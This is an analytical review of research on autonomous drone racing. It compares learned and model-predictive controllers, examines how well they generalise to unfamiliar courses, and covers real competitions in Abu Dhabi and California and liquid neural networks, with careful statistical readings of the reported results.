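The score, which Green and colleagues call the performance-weighted success score, is an average over the $N$ test courses:

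$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the drone completes at least one lap of course $i$ without crashing and 0 otherwise, and $t_i$ is its fastest lap time in seconds. A policy that completes every course in 8 seconds scores 0.125, the same as one that completes only half the courses but takes 4 seconds on each of those. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the success rate.

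Each policy flew 25 times on each course in simulation, from slightly different starting positions:

| Policy | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on many courses, with full state input | 0.165 | 69.8% |
| Trained on many courses, with images | 0.052 | 60.8% |
| Earlier method from Wang and colleagues | 0.022 | 2.4% |
| Trained on a single course | 0.0003 | 0% |

The policy with full state input received exact gate positions, while the image policy received a simulated camera view instead. The image policy succeeded almost as often but scored less than a third as much, which implies that its laps took roughly twice as long or more.

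People designed nine of the 40 test courses. The other 31 came from the same generator as the training courses, so most of the test courses were new but of a familiar kind. Green and colleagues do not give separate success rates for the two groups, so it is unclear how much worse the policy did on courses designed by people. Having only 40 courses also limits the precision of the results, even with 1,000 flights. If a policy passed 28 of 40 courses, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be about 53% to 83%.

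### Why an earlier method fell from 100% to 2.4%

The earlier method had looked far more successful in the paper that introduced it. *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) reported that the method completed every simulated flight on six new courses and all nine real laps flown on each.

Their method uses one policy to fly the drone and another to redesign the training courses. All the courses start as the same oval with eight gates. After every 100 updates to the racing policy, the second policy moves each gate by up to 1 metre along each horizontal axis and turns it by up to 6 degrees. It earns the most reward for courses that are harder than half of the current set but not among the hardest tenth, so the difficulty rises with the racing policy's skill.

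Simpler methods did worse. When Wang and colleagues moved the gates at random instead, the resulting policy completed only two of the six courses, and a policy trained on the oval alone completed none. Their own policy was also tested with gates that moved during the flight, which were absent from its training. It completed every flight with two gates moving at 0.6 m/s, but only 31% when they moved at 0.75 m/s.

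The later result shows that performance on six courses is weak evidence of performance on others. When Green and colleagues tested the older method, it still completed Figure8, BigS and Kidney, three of the original six courses. But it crashed on a fourth well-known course, SplitS, and failed on almost all the generated ones, even after the researchers limited its thrust to help it.

The 2.4% success rate and the score of 0.022 are hard to reconcile, because together they imply laps of about one second, while this policy's laps took almost five seconds or longer. The score may give full credit for a course on which only a few of the 25 flights succeeded. The 7.4-fold improvement that Green and colleagues report is a ratio of scores, so the new policy does not necessarily succeed 7.4 times as often.

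### Lap times and real flights

The table shows average lap times in seconds on the four courses that the researchers examined most closely. The single-course column gives the times of four separate policies, each flying the course it had trained on.

| Course | New policy, simulated | Wang and colleagues, simulated | Single-course policies, simulated | New policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.94 | 4.75 | 2.55 | 3.27 |
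| BigS | 4.51 | 7.51 | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 3.20 | 4.94 | 2.34 | 3.51 |
| SplitS | 5.14 | Crash | 4.70 | 5.28 |

On average, the single-course policies needed 14.5% less time than the new policy, so being able to fly unfamiliar courses made the new policy moderately slower. A team that learns the course shortly before a race can narrow this gap by training the new policy further on that course. The extra training produced faster laps than training from scratch, in less than a quarter of the training rounds.

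Green and colleagues also report that the new policy was 38% faster than the older method on the three courses both completed, but much of that gain may come from other changes in the set-up. The older method's lap times are identical to those Wang and colleagues published in 2024, when even a policy trained specially for Figure8 took 4.26 seconds. By 2026, a specially trained policy took 2.55 seconds on a course of the same name. The older method was only slightly slower than the specially trained policies of its own time. The clearer advance in 2026 was the number of new courses a policy could complete.

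The policy with full state input flew six laps on a real version of each of the four courses without crashing. Its laps took 6.6% longer on average than in simulation. The 24 laps covered only four layouts, and success on all four is compatible with a true success rate as low as 40% on new courses.

During these flights, a motion-capture system with cameras around the arena measured the drone's position, and a workstation on the ground ran the network. The results therefore show that the policy can handle a new arrangement of gates when it has nearly perfect information about where the drone and the gates are.

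The policy that used images flew only in simulation, and its images were much simpler than real ones. The next gate appeared at full brightness and each later gate was dimmer, so brightness indicated the order in which to fly through them. On a real drone, other software would have to find the gates and work out their order to produce such an image. The policy also received the drone's attitude, velocity and rotation rates. Green and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other families of courses, moving gates or new obstacles.

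### Learning and optimal control on a known course

Researchers have compared learned and hand-coded racing controllers more directly on a course known in advance. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a learned policy with two hand-coded controllers on the SplitS course, which has seven gates. Both hand-coded controllers rely on model predictive control:

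- Trajectory tracking first computes the fastest possible flight, which takes hours, and then tries to follow it moment by moment.
- Contouring control follows a path through the gates but chooses its own timing. It balances speed along the path against distance from it.

The learned policy had no path to follow. At each step, it earned a reward for getting closer to the next gate:

$$r_k = |g - p_{k-1}| - |g - p_k| - b\,|\omega_k|$$

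Here $g$ is the centre of the gate, $p_{k-1}$ and $p_k$ are the drone's previous and current positions, and $\omega_k$ is its rotation rate. The last term discourages unnecessary spinning.

All three controllers were developed with a simple model of the drone. The researchers then tested them with that model, with a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The simulated tests used 50 starting positions.

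| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

The learned policy performed much better after the dynamics changed, but it was flying a course it had trained on. Policies of this type can fail when a single gate is added to the course.

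The hand-coded controllers were flying at the drone's limit, with little power left to correct mistakes. When earlier researchers restricted the available thrust, trajectory tracking succeeded every time on the real drone, with laps of 6.12 seconds, 14% slower than the learned policy's. Contouring control also flew reliably after an expert tuned it at the track. Its laps took about 5.8 seconds, 8% slower than the learned policy's.

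To find out why learning did better, Song and colleagues trained another network to follow the same precomputed trajectory as the hand-coded controller. This network followed the trajectory less accurately than model predictive control did and also failed in the realistic simulation. A network trained to make progress towards the gates succeeded there, even without domain randomisation. The advantage therefore came from the training goal. A controller that must follow a fixed trajectory steers back to it even when another route to the gate would be safer.

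### What a new course means for a controller with a gate map

A later hand-coded controller, *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. It gave contouring control more freedom between the gates and completed all its real flights on SplitS.

MPCC stands for model predictive contouring control. As *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) explains, it plans and controls the flight in a single calculation, and needs only a smooth path as a guide. The path does not have to be one that the drone could fly exactly. *Time-Optimal Online Replanning for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2022) adds that the controller works out the timing in real time. Leaving out some smaller terms, it repeatedly looks a short way ahead and minimises

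$$J = \sum_k \left( q_l\,|e^l_k|^2 + q_c\,|e^c_k|^2 - \mu\,v_{\theta,k} \right)$$

The term $e^c$ is the drone's sideways distance from the path, $e^l$ is its error along the path, and $v_\theta$ is its speed of progress. The weights $q_c$, $q_l$ and $\mu$ set how much each term counts.

In the original MPCC, engineers increase the weight on sideways distance near each gate so the drone stays close to the path there. With $n$ gates, this requires $2n + 4$ settings, or 18 for SplitS. Some of these settings are specific to individual gates, so engineers must retune them when the gates move.

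MPCC++ replaces them with an imaginary tunnel that is wide between the gates and narrow at each one. The drone may fly anywhere inside the tunnel, which leaves only eight settings to tune. The tunnel is a strict limit in principle, but Krinner and colleagues implemented it as a strong penalty because the strict version could leave the software without a solution in the time available.

To prepare such a controller for a new course, engineers enter the positions and order of the gates. The software then draws a curve through the gates' centres and builds a tunnel around it. It also computes a slower, safe lap in advance, which helps ensure that the drone can continue after each short plan. The controller does not rely on stored information about earlier courses, so it cannot turn right merely because a previous course began with a right turn.

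The controller can also fail for other reasons. Krinner and colleagues assume that the gate positions are highly accurate. They tuned the controller's eight settings over 600 simulated flights of three laps each, all on SplitS, and fitted their model of air resistance to data from the same course. They do not report whether the settings and the model would work as well elsewhere, but they found they could change the width of the tunnel without retuning the controller.

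The only lap times that compare these controllers with the new learned policy also come from SplitS. Green and colleagues report 5.42 seconds for their policy, 5.67 for MPCC and 5.38 for MPCC++. They argue that their policy generalises better because it needs no tuning for each course. This criticism is fair for the original MPCC but less certain for MPCC++, which no longer has separate settings for each gate.

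The times may also come from different kinds of test. The figures for MPCC and MPCC++ match the times from real flights by Krinner and colleagues, but the learned policy's time appears to come from a simulation that used the same drone's specifications. In simulation, MPCC++ took between 5.09 and 5.37 seconds, depending on the version and the simulator.

The success rates are not comparable. MPCC++ had a success rate of 100% and MPCC 59.3% in ten real flights of three laps each, all on SplitS, the course they had been tuned for. The learned policy's 69.8% is an average over 40 courses it had never flown. A fair test would give MPCC++ the gate maps of those 40 courses, keep its settings fixed and count the crashes.

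Needing an exact gate map is a practical weakness that learning can help with. *Beauty and the Beast* (Kaufmann, Gehrig and colleagues, 2018) described a hybrid system that needed only rough gate positions, which a single demonstration flight could supply. A network used camera images to estimate the exact positions of the nearest gates and the uncertainty of those estimates, and hand-coded software controlled the flight. The system flew new courses on a real drone that year. Green and colleagues added a single network that converts gate positions or images into flight commands.

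### Racing an opponent on a new course

Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, raced learned and hand-coded planners against each other, including on courses that the learned planner had not trained on. A drone that broke a safety rule lost. Otherwise, the drone that spent the most time in the lead won. The drone behind was responsible for avoiding a collision.

The simplest planner used model predictive control. It predicted the opponent's path and planned its own in response. A second hand-coded planner treated the race as a game and searched for a pair of trajectories, one for each drone, such that neither drone could do better by changing only its own. When the simulator paused to let both planners finish their calculations, the game planner won every race against the simplest one.

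When the simulator ran continuously, the game planner lost its advantage at high speed. Planning typically took about 60 milliseconds but sometimes more than two seconds. A drone flying at 3 m/s covers 6 metres in two seconds, and the rules allowed it to stray only 2 metres from the course.

The team therefore trained a network to play the same game. The network outputs a series of control inputs, and an optimisation step changes them as little as possible to make them flyable. A hand-coded controller then carries them out. This hybrid planner takes 3.5 milliseconds to compute each plan.

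Papuc and colleagues trained one network on four courses and raced it on others against a stronger version of model predictive control, which assumed that the other drone would choose its own best route along the track. The hybrid won consistently in simulation, and eight real races on a new three-lobed course followed the same trend. The hybrid did slightly worse than networks trained for the particular course.

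These races show that a learned strategy can carry over to new courses, but they were an easier test of flying than the 40-course benchmark. The maximum speed was 3 m/s, whereas MPCC++ has flown at more than 22 m/s. Both planners received the course layout and the opponent's exact state, and a motion-capture system tracked the drones. The learned part also had less to do, because the optimisation step and hand-coded controller kept its plans flyable. This may help explain why four training courses were enough.

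### Obstacles and misplaced gates

When a course has obstacles between the gates, a drone with a depth camera must fly through the gates and avoid the obstacles, even though the two can look alike in a depth image. If training penalizes the drone for approaching any solid object, it may learn to fly around the gates.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse, Unknown, and Cluttered Tracks for Robust Vision-Based Drone Racing*, trained a policy in two phases. In the first, the simulated drone could pass through obstacles with only a small penalty, so it could practise whole courses instead of crashing at the start of each one. In the second, collisions ended the flight. The resulting policy flew faster than one trained with flight-ending collisions from the start, and succeeded about as often.

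The training courses were circles, zigzags and ellipses, which together included straight flight, left turns and right turns. The researchers also gave the policy inaccurate gate positions. The program increased the error for the drone's next flight if it passed more than three gates, and reduced it if the drone passed fewer than three. As the positions became less reliable, the policy had to learn to recognise gates in the depth image.

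The team then tested the policy in another simulator, on new courses in a factory and a forest. It made ten flights in each place at each level of error:

| Largest error in gate position along each axis | Factory | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.6 m | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.9 m | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 1.2 m | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The drone's top speed fell from just over 5 m/s to about 4.5 m/s as the errors in gate position grew. Yu, Hu and colleagues report that in the failed flights at high error, the drone followed a wrong gate position too far off course and missed the gate, but did not collide with anything. In a separate test, a policy trained with accurate positions failed almost every time at an error of 0.9 metres.

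The policy flew a real drone around a zigzag, a circle and a U-shaped course with trees and boxes in the way. The researchers then moved the gates on two of the courses, by more than a metre in some cases, without updating the positions they gave the policy. The drone still passed through all the gates. MPCC++ has no comparable result, since its developers assumed accurate positions. However, Yu, Hu and colleagues do not say how many real flights they made, and they used motion capture to measure the drone's movement.

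Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), another team from the same university, reported a failure on new layouts in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles*. They trained policies on three courses, starting with slow flight and no obstacles, then adding obstacles and raising the speed. Between flights, they moved the obstacles but kept the general arrangement of the gates. Policies trained in a single step, without the easier stages, never finished a course.

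In simulation, their method succeeded in all ten flights on each course with two or three obstacles between each pair of gates. With five obstacles, the success rate was 70% to 80%. The real drone completed three flights on each course at up to 8 m/s, with the obstacles in different places each time.

Sun and colleagues' policy had a 100% success rate when gates moved by up to half a metre along each axis, but the rate fell to between 60% and 80% when they moved by up to 1 metre. Training had included horizontal shifts of up to 1 metre but vertical shifts of only up to 0.3 metres, so unfamiliar gate heights may partly explain the drop. Sun and colleagues state that the policy fails on entirely new course layouts.

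They describe this as an open problem for reinforcement learning in general, but the policy from Yu, Hu and colleagues had already flown new layouts with obstacles. Training is probably the main reason for the difference, since that policy had practised on three families of courses. It was also slower, at about 5 m/s compared with 8 m/s. The two teams used different drones and courses, so these speeds do not show how much the broader training slowed the policy. Neither team tested a hand-coded planner on its courses.

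## Drone-racing contests at unfamiliar venues

In most of the real racing flights described so far, a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position. Public contests allow only onboard sensors. The organisers give every team the same drone and build the course in a hall that the teams do not control.

A drone steered by neural networks won the contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, finishing in less than half the time of a rival that followed a precomputed trajectory. This is strong evidence that a learned policy can cope with forces its simulator did not predict. It is weaker evidence about how such a policy performs on unfamiliar courses, because the teams practised in the hall for days and the winner used a map of the gates. At a contest in California in September 2026, 15 teams tried their software on a real drone and a course that were both new to them, and only two finished.

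### Swift and its laboratory course

Bahnam and colleagues report that the top speed of autonomous drones in early contests rose from 0.6 m/s in 2016 to 9.2 m/s in 2019, when human pilots were still faster on comparable courses.

In 2022, a University of Zurich drone called Swift became the first to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Its developers described it in *Nature* the following year. A neural network found the gates in camera images, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning set the thrust and rotation rates. Swift reached about 22 m/s.

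The races took place on an indoor course about 25 metres square. According to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (2026), Swift's developers had designed the course and trained the system for it, and the drone flew worse when the lighting changed. They had also used motion capture to measure the errors in Swift's position estimates, then trained a model to correct them. A team could not do this at a venue without a tracking system.

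### How MonoRace finds its position

The Abu Dhabi contest did not allow external tracking. The course had 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres by 30 metres. Each drone had one camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The organisers did not let teams alter the course or measure it precisely.

MonoRace, the winning system from Delft University of Technology, combines a neural network with hand-coded software. The network marks the pixels in each image that belong to a gate. The software fits straight lines to the marked edges and takes the points where the lines cross as the gate's corners. It matches these to the corners predicted from its current position estimate and a map of the gates. It then calculates the camera's position from the matched corners and the known size and position of each gate.

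A Kalman filter, a standard hand-coded method for combining uncertain measurements, merges the result with the inertial readings. It assigns each camera-based position a variance that depends on the distance to the gate $d$, the number of corners found $N_c$ and the number of gates in view $N_g$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{0.02\,d^2}{N_c^2\,N_g}$$

The expected error is about 35 centimetres when four corners of one gate are visible 10 metres away, and about 13 centimetres when eight corners are visible across two gates at that distance. The filter therefore relies more on the inertial sensor when the only visible gate is far away or partly hidden.

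Small timing and alignment errors matter more at high speed. Images reach the filter about 17 milliseconds late, and at 28 m/s the drone covers nearly half a metre in that time. The software therefore corrects its estimate for the moment the camera took the image, then replays the later inertial readings. In a simulation of the contest course, this reduced the position error from 29 to 10 centimetres.

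The camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle could change after a crash or repair. An unnoticed turn of 2 degrees shifts the apparent position of a gate 10 metres away by about 35 centimetres. The Delft team corrected for this by flying the course with one of its slower networks, then searching for the camera angles that best aligned the mapped gates with those in the recorded images. Starting from errors of 2 degrees in each angle, the search came within about 1 degree of a separate calibration after 40 steps. This let the team adjust to each drone without a tracking system, but the adjustment used flights through the actual course at the venue.

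### A small network trained on varied drones

The estimated state goes to a second network, which replaces the path planner, the tracking controller and the inner loop that normally controls rotation. This network has three layers of 64 neurons and sends commands straight to the four motors 500 times a second. Its inputs include the drone's motion, the speed of each motor, and the positions of the current and next gates.

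The Delft team trained its controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator with no images. As with the racing policy from Song and colleagues, most of the reward came from progress towards the next gate. The team penalised the controller for passing a gate off-centre, turning the camera too far from the next gate and changing motor commands suddenly. They added the last penalty after an early policy kept switching the motors between minimum and maximum until they overheated.

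The simulator's model of the drone contains about 30 adjustable numbers. Its equation for thrust, for example, is

$$T = k_\omega\,(1 + k_\alpha\,\alpha + k_{hor}\,\mu)\sum_{i=1}^{4}\omega_i^2$$

where $\omega_i$ is the speed of motor $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\mu$ describe how air flows through and across the propellers. These airflow terms matter at racing speed, when the same motor speed can produce quite different amounts of thrust. The team estimated each number from fast real flights, giving a nominal value $k_0$. At the start of each simulated flight, the program drew a new value at random:

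$$k = k_0\,(1 + \varepsilon), \qquad -\delta \le \varepsilon \le \delta$$

For the most cautious network, $\delta$ was 0.5 for nearly every number, so one simulated drone could have three times the drag of another. Each rotor also had its own values for how strongly it turned the drone, so some simulated drones responded unevenly, as a real one might with a chipped propeller. The network did not receive any of the values drawn and had to learn commands that worked across the whole range.

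On the fastest lap, the measured forces on the drone, its turning moments and its motor speeds all differed substantially from the nominal model. They mostly stayed within 30% of it but sometimes went further, and the drone remained stable. Bahnam and colleagues credit this stability to heavy randomisation in training. This is plausible, but they did not fly a network trained without randomisation for comparison. The forces that differed by more than 30% may also still have been within the training range, since training for that network had varied most of the model's parameters by 45%.

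A hand-coded controller can also tolerate a wrong model by correcting the resulting errors. The third-placed team in Abu Dhabi used a model that ignored air resistance and tuned the controller to deal with any mismatch. The team notes that each drone behaves slightly differently and that a crash can change a drone's behaviour considerably. It suggests adaptive control and learned control as possible remedies.

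### The April 2025 results

The main event, the Grand Challenge, was a two-lap time trial that counted only each team's fastest run. MonoRace won it, along with a straight-line race and a knockout tournament against human pilots. The Delft team entered several networks during the competition, naming each after its best time in seconds. M17 won the Grand Challenge, and the faster M16 flew in the last two rounds of the knockout.

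| Round | Network | MonoRace time | Opponent's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17 | 17.18 s | None recorded |
| Semi-final | M16 | 16.59 s | None recorded |
| Final | M16 | None recorded | None recorded |

MonoRace flew its fastest run in the semi-final. It took 16.56 seconds by the drone's own timing, the figure usually quoted. The drone's top speed on the course was 28.2 m/s, or about 100 km/h.

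All three opponents were former world champions, but none has a recorded time in the heat against MonoRace, presumably because they did not finish. MonoRace has no recorded time in the final either, and Bahnam and colleagues do not explain how the organisers chose the winner. In their announcement on Business Wire, the organisers say that the drone outpaced a leading human pilot. Better evidence that it was faster comes from the other heats, where the fastest time any of the three pilots recorded was 19.71 seconds.

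The tournament was a test of speed more than reliability. The most reliable network, M23, succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and its best time was about 23 seconds. The exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 75% to 96%. Most of the five failures involved hardware or unfinished software. M17 succeeded in five of seven flights, which is compatible with a true success rate from 29% to 96%.

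To make its slower networks fly more cautiously, the team stopped rewarding progress beyond a set speed and trained them with narrower gates. M23's training gates had an opening of 0.4 metres, compared with 0.55 metres for most of M16's gates. The simulator treated the drone as a point, and training with narrower openings left M23 more room in the real gates for the drone's width and for errors in its estimated position.

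### Crashes that the simulator could not predict

Before relying on a network, the team tested it in 100 simulated flights, varying all the physical values by up to 30%. The average simulated times were close to the real ones. The simulated crash rates predicted real crashes less well, with every network succeeding in about 90% of simulated flights.

M17 succeeded in five of seven attempts, too small a sample to contradict a success rate of 90%. The causes of the crashes are more informative, because the simulator included none of them. The simulator gave the network the drone's exact state, so it could test how the network responded to unexpected forces but not to a wrong position estimate. The simulated drones also came from the same random process as those used in training, so they varied in ways that were already familiar to the network.

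Both of M17's crashes began when accelerometer readings exceeded the sensor's limit of 16 times gravity. The drone could produce thrust of up to seven times the force of gravity, and vibration added the rest. The sensor's output then became erratic, the position estimate went wrong within moments, and the drone flew into a gate. This happened mainly in the split-S, where the drone passes through an upper gate and then dives back through another directly below it. The learned policy flew so aggressively that it took the hand-coded estimator outside the conditions it was designed for.

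The team repaired the fault by hand. The software now compares the measured acceleration with the acceleration that the drone model predicts, and uses the prediction when

$$|a_{model} - a_{measured}| > 22\ \text{m/s}^2$$

It also gives the camera more weight while this lasts. M17 completed two of four flights before the repair and all three afterwards. If the repair had made no difference, there would still have been about a 29% chance of both crashes falling among the first four flights. The log of one crash is stronger evidence. The team used the repaired software to reconstruct the drone's path into the gate from that log, while the original estimate had drifted away from it.

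A long camera cable also bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone completed both laps of one flight with half its images corrupted. In the flight with 75% corrupted, it finished one lap, flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through another gate and hit the next. In another flight, the camera stopped working entirely and the drone crashed. The system survived partial failures mainly because its hand-coded checks rejected implausible corners and the filter carried the estimate forward until the next good image.

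MonoRace could not detect other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it caught up with a slower one, flew into it and finished third.

### What was new to the winning system

The networks that raced in Abu Dhabi had trained on a simulation of that course. The simulator's boundaries matched the hall, and training flights started either near the real starting position or at random points inside the flight area. For M16, the team also narrowed gates 2 and 6. The networks then flew the real drone with no further training on real flights, which tested zero-shot transfer from simulation to reality but not to a new layout. Policies trained on one course usually crash on others, and Bahnam and colleagues report no flights of these networks anywhere else.

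The teams already knew the hall by race day. Each team had practised on the official course for 30 to 60 minutes a day during the ten days before the event, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, the account by the third-placed team, from the South Korean university KAIST. At another practice session, in January, most teams struggled with the "ladder-up", a climbing manoeuvre, and the organisers removed it from the final course.

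Some press reports overstate how unfamiliar the task was. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* states that MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course. But the software that Bahnam and colleagues describe works out the drone's position from the known coordinates of each gate, so it could not fly without such a map. Popular Science reports that the team did not train the system on one specific track, which also conflicts with the training set-up. It also dates the race to November 2025 instead of April.

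Both articles cover the version of the work that *Science Robotics* published on 14 October 2026. The results they report, including the 16.56-second time, match those in the earlier preprint. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the control network receives an estimated state from a separate perception process and that training involved no simulated vision. He added that varying weight, battery voltage, drag and propeller condition lets the trained network control different drones. The contest supports this claim about new vehicles better than it supports any claim about new courses.

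The gate detector was probably the part of MonoRace best prepared for a new place. The team trained it on about 500 real images and 3,500 artificial ones, which it made by pasting distorted pictures of gates onto photographs of warehouses, car parks and empty halls, and varying the colours. The team intended to use the detector in new surroundings without labelling more images. The detector still depends on the gates being rectangular, whereas human pilots can fly through other shapes without special training.

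### A planned trajectory on the same course

The KAIST team flew the same model of drone with a hand-coded planner and controller. Before the race, its software computed the fastest trajectory through the gates, then adjusted the direction the drone faced to keep the next gate in view. During the flight, model predictive control kept the drone on this trajectory. The team located the drone by combining visual-inertial odometry, which tracks features from image to image, with a network that found the corners of gates.

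| | MonoRace | KAIST |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of position | Gate corners and inertial sensor | Visual-inertial odometry, corrected by gate corners |
| Images per second | 90 | 30 |
| Choice of route | By the network, during flight | Computed before the race |
| Commands | Motor commands, 500 per second | Thrust and rotation, 200 per second |
| Best time for two laps | 16.56 s | 36.8 s |
| Top speed on the course | 28.2 m/s | 12.0 m/s |

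The controllers account for only part of learned control's apparently decisive win. The KAIST researchers acknowledge that they did not push the drone to its physical limits. In the straight-line race, the same system reached 16.4 m/s and stayed within 20 centimetres of its planned path on average, so the controller could fly faster than it did on the main course.

Errors in the drone's position estimates limited how fast it could safely fly. In the KAIST recordings from several courses, visual-inertial odometry alone had a typical position error of 1.04 metres, and gate detections reduced this to 0.56 metres. The drone is about 30 centimetres wide, so its centre must pass within 60 centimetres of the gate's centre. The errors may have been smaller close to the gates, where corrections were most frequent. The matte curtains around the course gave the odometry few visual features to track.

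The learned gate detector was the first part of the KAIST system to fail at the new venue. It had trained on 2,000 labelled images from various tracks and was unreliable when the team arrived. The hall differed greatly from the earlier tracks, and the short exposure needed to prevent motion blur made the images dark. The team collected more images on site and retrained the detector, which eventually worked. The hand-coded planner needed only the new gate positions, although the team also tuned it during practice.

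Control did matter at higher speeds. In its last session, the KAIST team raised the planned top speed to 14 m/s, a speed it had never tested. The drone completed the first lap one second faster than in the third-placed run, then hit a gate in a sharp turn at the start of the second lap. Its average distance from the planned path had grown from 35 to 46 centimetres. The team's model left out air resistance. The trajectory was also fixed in advance, so the drone could not choose a new route after a large error.

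Song and colleagues' laboratory comparison gives a rough idea of how much control alone might contribute to the gap. Their trajectory-tracking controller, slowed down until it was reliable, took 14% longer per lap than the learned policy when both had accurate position measurements. Adding 14% to MonoRace's time gives about 19 seconds, far short of 36.8 seconds. By that estimate, most of the 20-second gap came from perception and caution. The estimate could understate control's contribution, because following a fixed trajectory may do more harm when the position is uncertain. Neither team ran both controllers with the same state estimator, which would be necessary to settle the question.

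Some MonoRace networks also fly more cautiously than others. M23 took about seven seconds longer than M16 with the same cameras, drone and type of controller. It still finished well ahead of the KAIST drone.

### January 2026

The Abu Dhabi league held its next championship on 21 and 22 January 2026. TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, set the fastest autonomous lap at 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The Delft team was second with 12.832 seconds. The 2025 time of 16.56 seconds covered two laps, so it is not comparable with these times.

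*On Your Own* (2025), by TII Racing's researchers, had already described professional-level flight both with and without external tracking. Their perception and control software does not need to be adjusted against precise position measurements, which Swift's developers had relied on.

The human pilot MinChan Kim, a world champion, won the main event this time, beating TII Racing's drone in a best-of-nine series. Fast Company Middle East reports that they had four wins each when the drone hit a gate in the last race. The drone's four wins in nine races are consistent with a true chance of winning each race anywhere between 14% and 79%, so the series does not show which was better. It does show that a drone with the fastest autonomous lap could still lose by crashing, which might easily have happened in the 2025 knockout format too.

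### Fifteen teams and a drone they had never flown

The AI Grand Prix, founded by the American defence company Anduril, was a harder test of moving from simulation to reality. About 3,000 teams entered. After two rounds in a simulator, 15 went on to a physical qualifier in Costa Mesa, California, in September 2026.

Lupa.cz's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech report based on interviews with one of the teams, describes the conditions. Each team had eight days and four identical drones, and was out of the contest if it disabled all four. Nobody knew beforehand exactly where the gates would stand. The drones had a camera, an accelerometer and a gyroscope, but no satellite positioning or LiDAR. Teams had to fly two laps of a course with gates 1.5 metres wide, the same size as in Abu Dhabi.

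In California, only two teams completed both laps, and each took more than a minute, or over 30 seconds per lap on average. Lupa.cz does not report what kind of controller they used. *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) reports that a Georgia Tech team had flown a lap in about 17 seconds in the second virtual round. The virtual and physical courses differed, so the slower lap times do not directly measure the gap between simulation and reality.

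The Georgia Tech team avoided reinforcement learning and used established model-based methods for perception, state estimation and control because its members expected these to be safer on real hardware. The team placed seventh in the virtual rounds, which shows that such methods could compete in simulation. Troha wrote her report before the physical qualifier, so it does not cover how these methods performed there.

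Remānguys, the Czech team, used a learned controller. Its network takes an estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation and outputs four motor commands, much like the network in MonoRace. The team trained it with 4,096 simulated drones flying at once. For the qualifier, however, the team chose a slow procedure in which the drone found one gate, flew through it and only then looked for the next. The drone did not finish the course, but the team still placed ninth. A team from Kazakhstan sent its drone off at full speed, and it hit the frame of the first gate.

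Jan Sechovec, a co-founder of Remānguys, said a simulator can miss differences such as how the real motors respond, how a draining battery affects the drone and small changes in where the battery sits. Domain randomisation can cover such differences if the team knows roughly how large they are. The Delft team had estimated its drone's properties from fast flights before choosing how much to vary them, but the California teams had only basic information about the drone before they arrived. Remānguys has since used its flight recordings to calibrate its simulator and reports much faster laps, but so far only in simulation.

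The low completion rate may also reflect inexperience, since some teams were new to racing hardware and the Georgia Tech members had started the project as a weekend activity. Still, the qualifier is the closest that drone racing comes to testing complete systems in an unfamiliar setting, and most of the systems failed it despite several days to adapt.

The ten best teams qualified for a final in Ohio. Drone Champions League, a partner in the contest, originally announced the final for November 2026. AI Grand Prix's *Official Rules* allow the finalists to train on the course before race day, as teams could before the races in Abu Dhabi.

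## Changes of season and scenery: the liquid-network experiments

In Abu Dhabi, the KAIST team's gate detector was unreliable at first because the hall looked unlike the places in its training images. Most of the learned policies described so far use depth images, LiDAR or an estimated position, which change little with the scenery. Colour images change much more, so a policy that steers from them can fail when the scenery is unfamiliar.

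In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained six kinds of network to fly a drone to a chair in a wood, then tested them on a campus lawn and a brick patio. A liquid network, a type whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input, performed best. It reached the chair in 36 of 40 flights on the lawn and 27 of 40 on the patio.

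The MIT team concludes that this level of robustness is exclusive to liquid networks. Its flights are good evidence that the type of network can matter a great deal in new scenery. The claim that only liquid networks can do this is much weaker, because drones with other kinds of network have since flown in unfamiliar places using pretrained vision models. All six systems in the study were neural networks, so it provides no evidence about hand-coded flight.

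### A neuron with a variable time constant

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its state, from one image to the next. A common type, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, updates its state once per image, however much time has passed. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, proposed neurons whose state changes continuously. For one neuron with state $x$ and input $I$, the equation is:

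$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I)\right]x + f(x, I)\,A$$

Training sets the constants $\tau$ and $A$ and the weights inside $f$, a function whose value here lies between 0 and 1. At any moment, the neuron is moving towards a resting value $x^*$ with a time constant $\tau_{eff}$:

$$x^* = \frac{f A}{1/\tau + f}, \qquad \tau_{eff} = \frac{1}{1/\tau + f}$$

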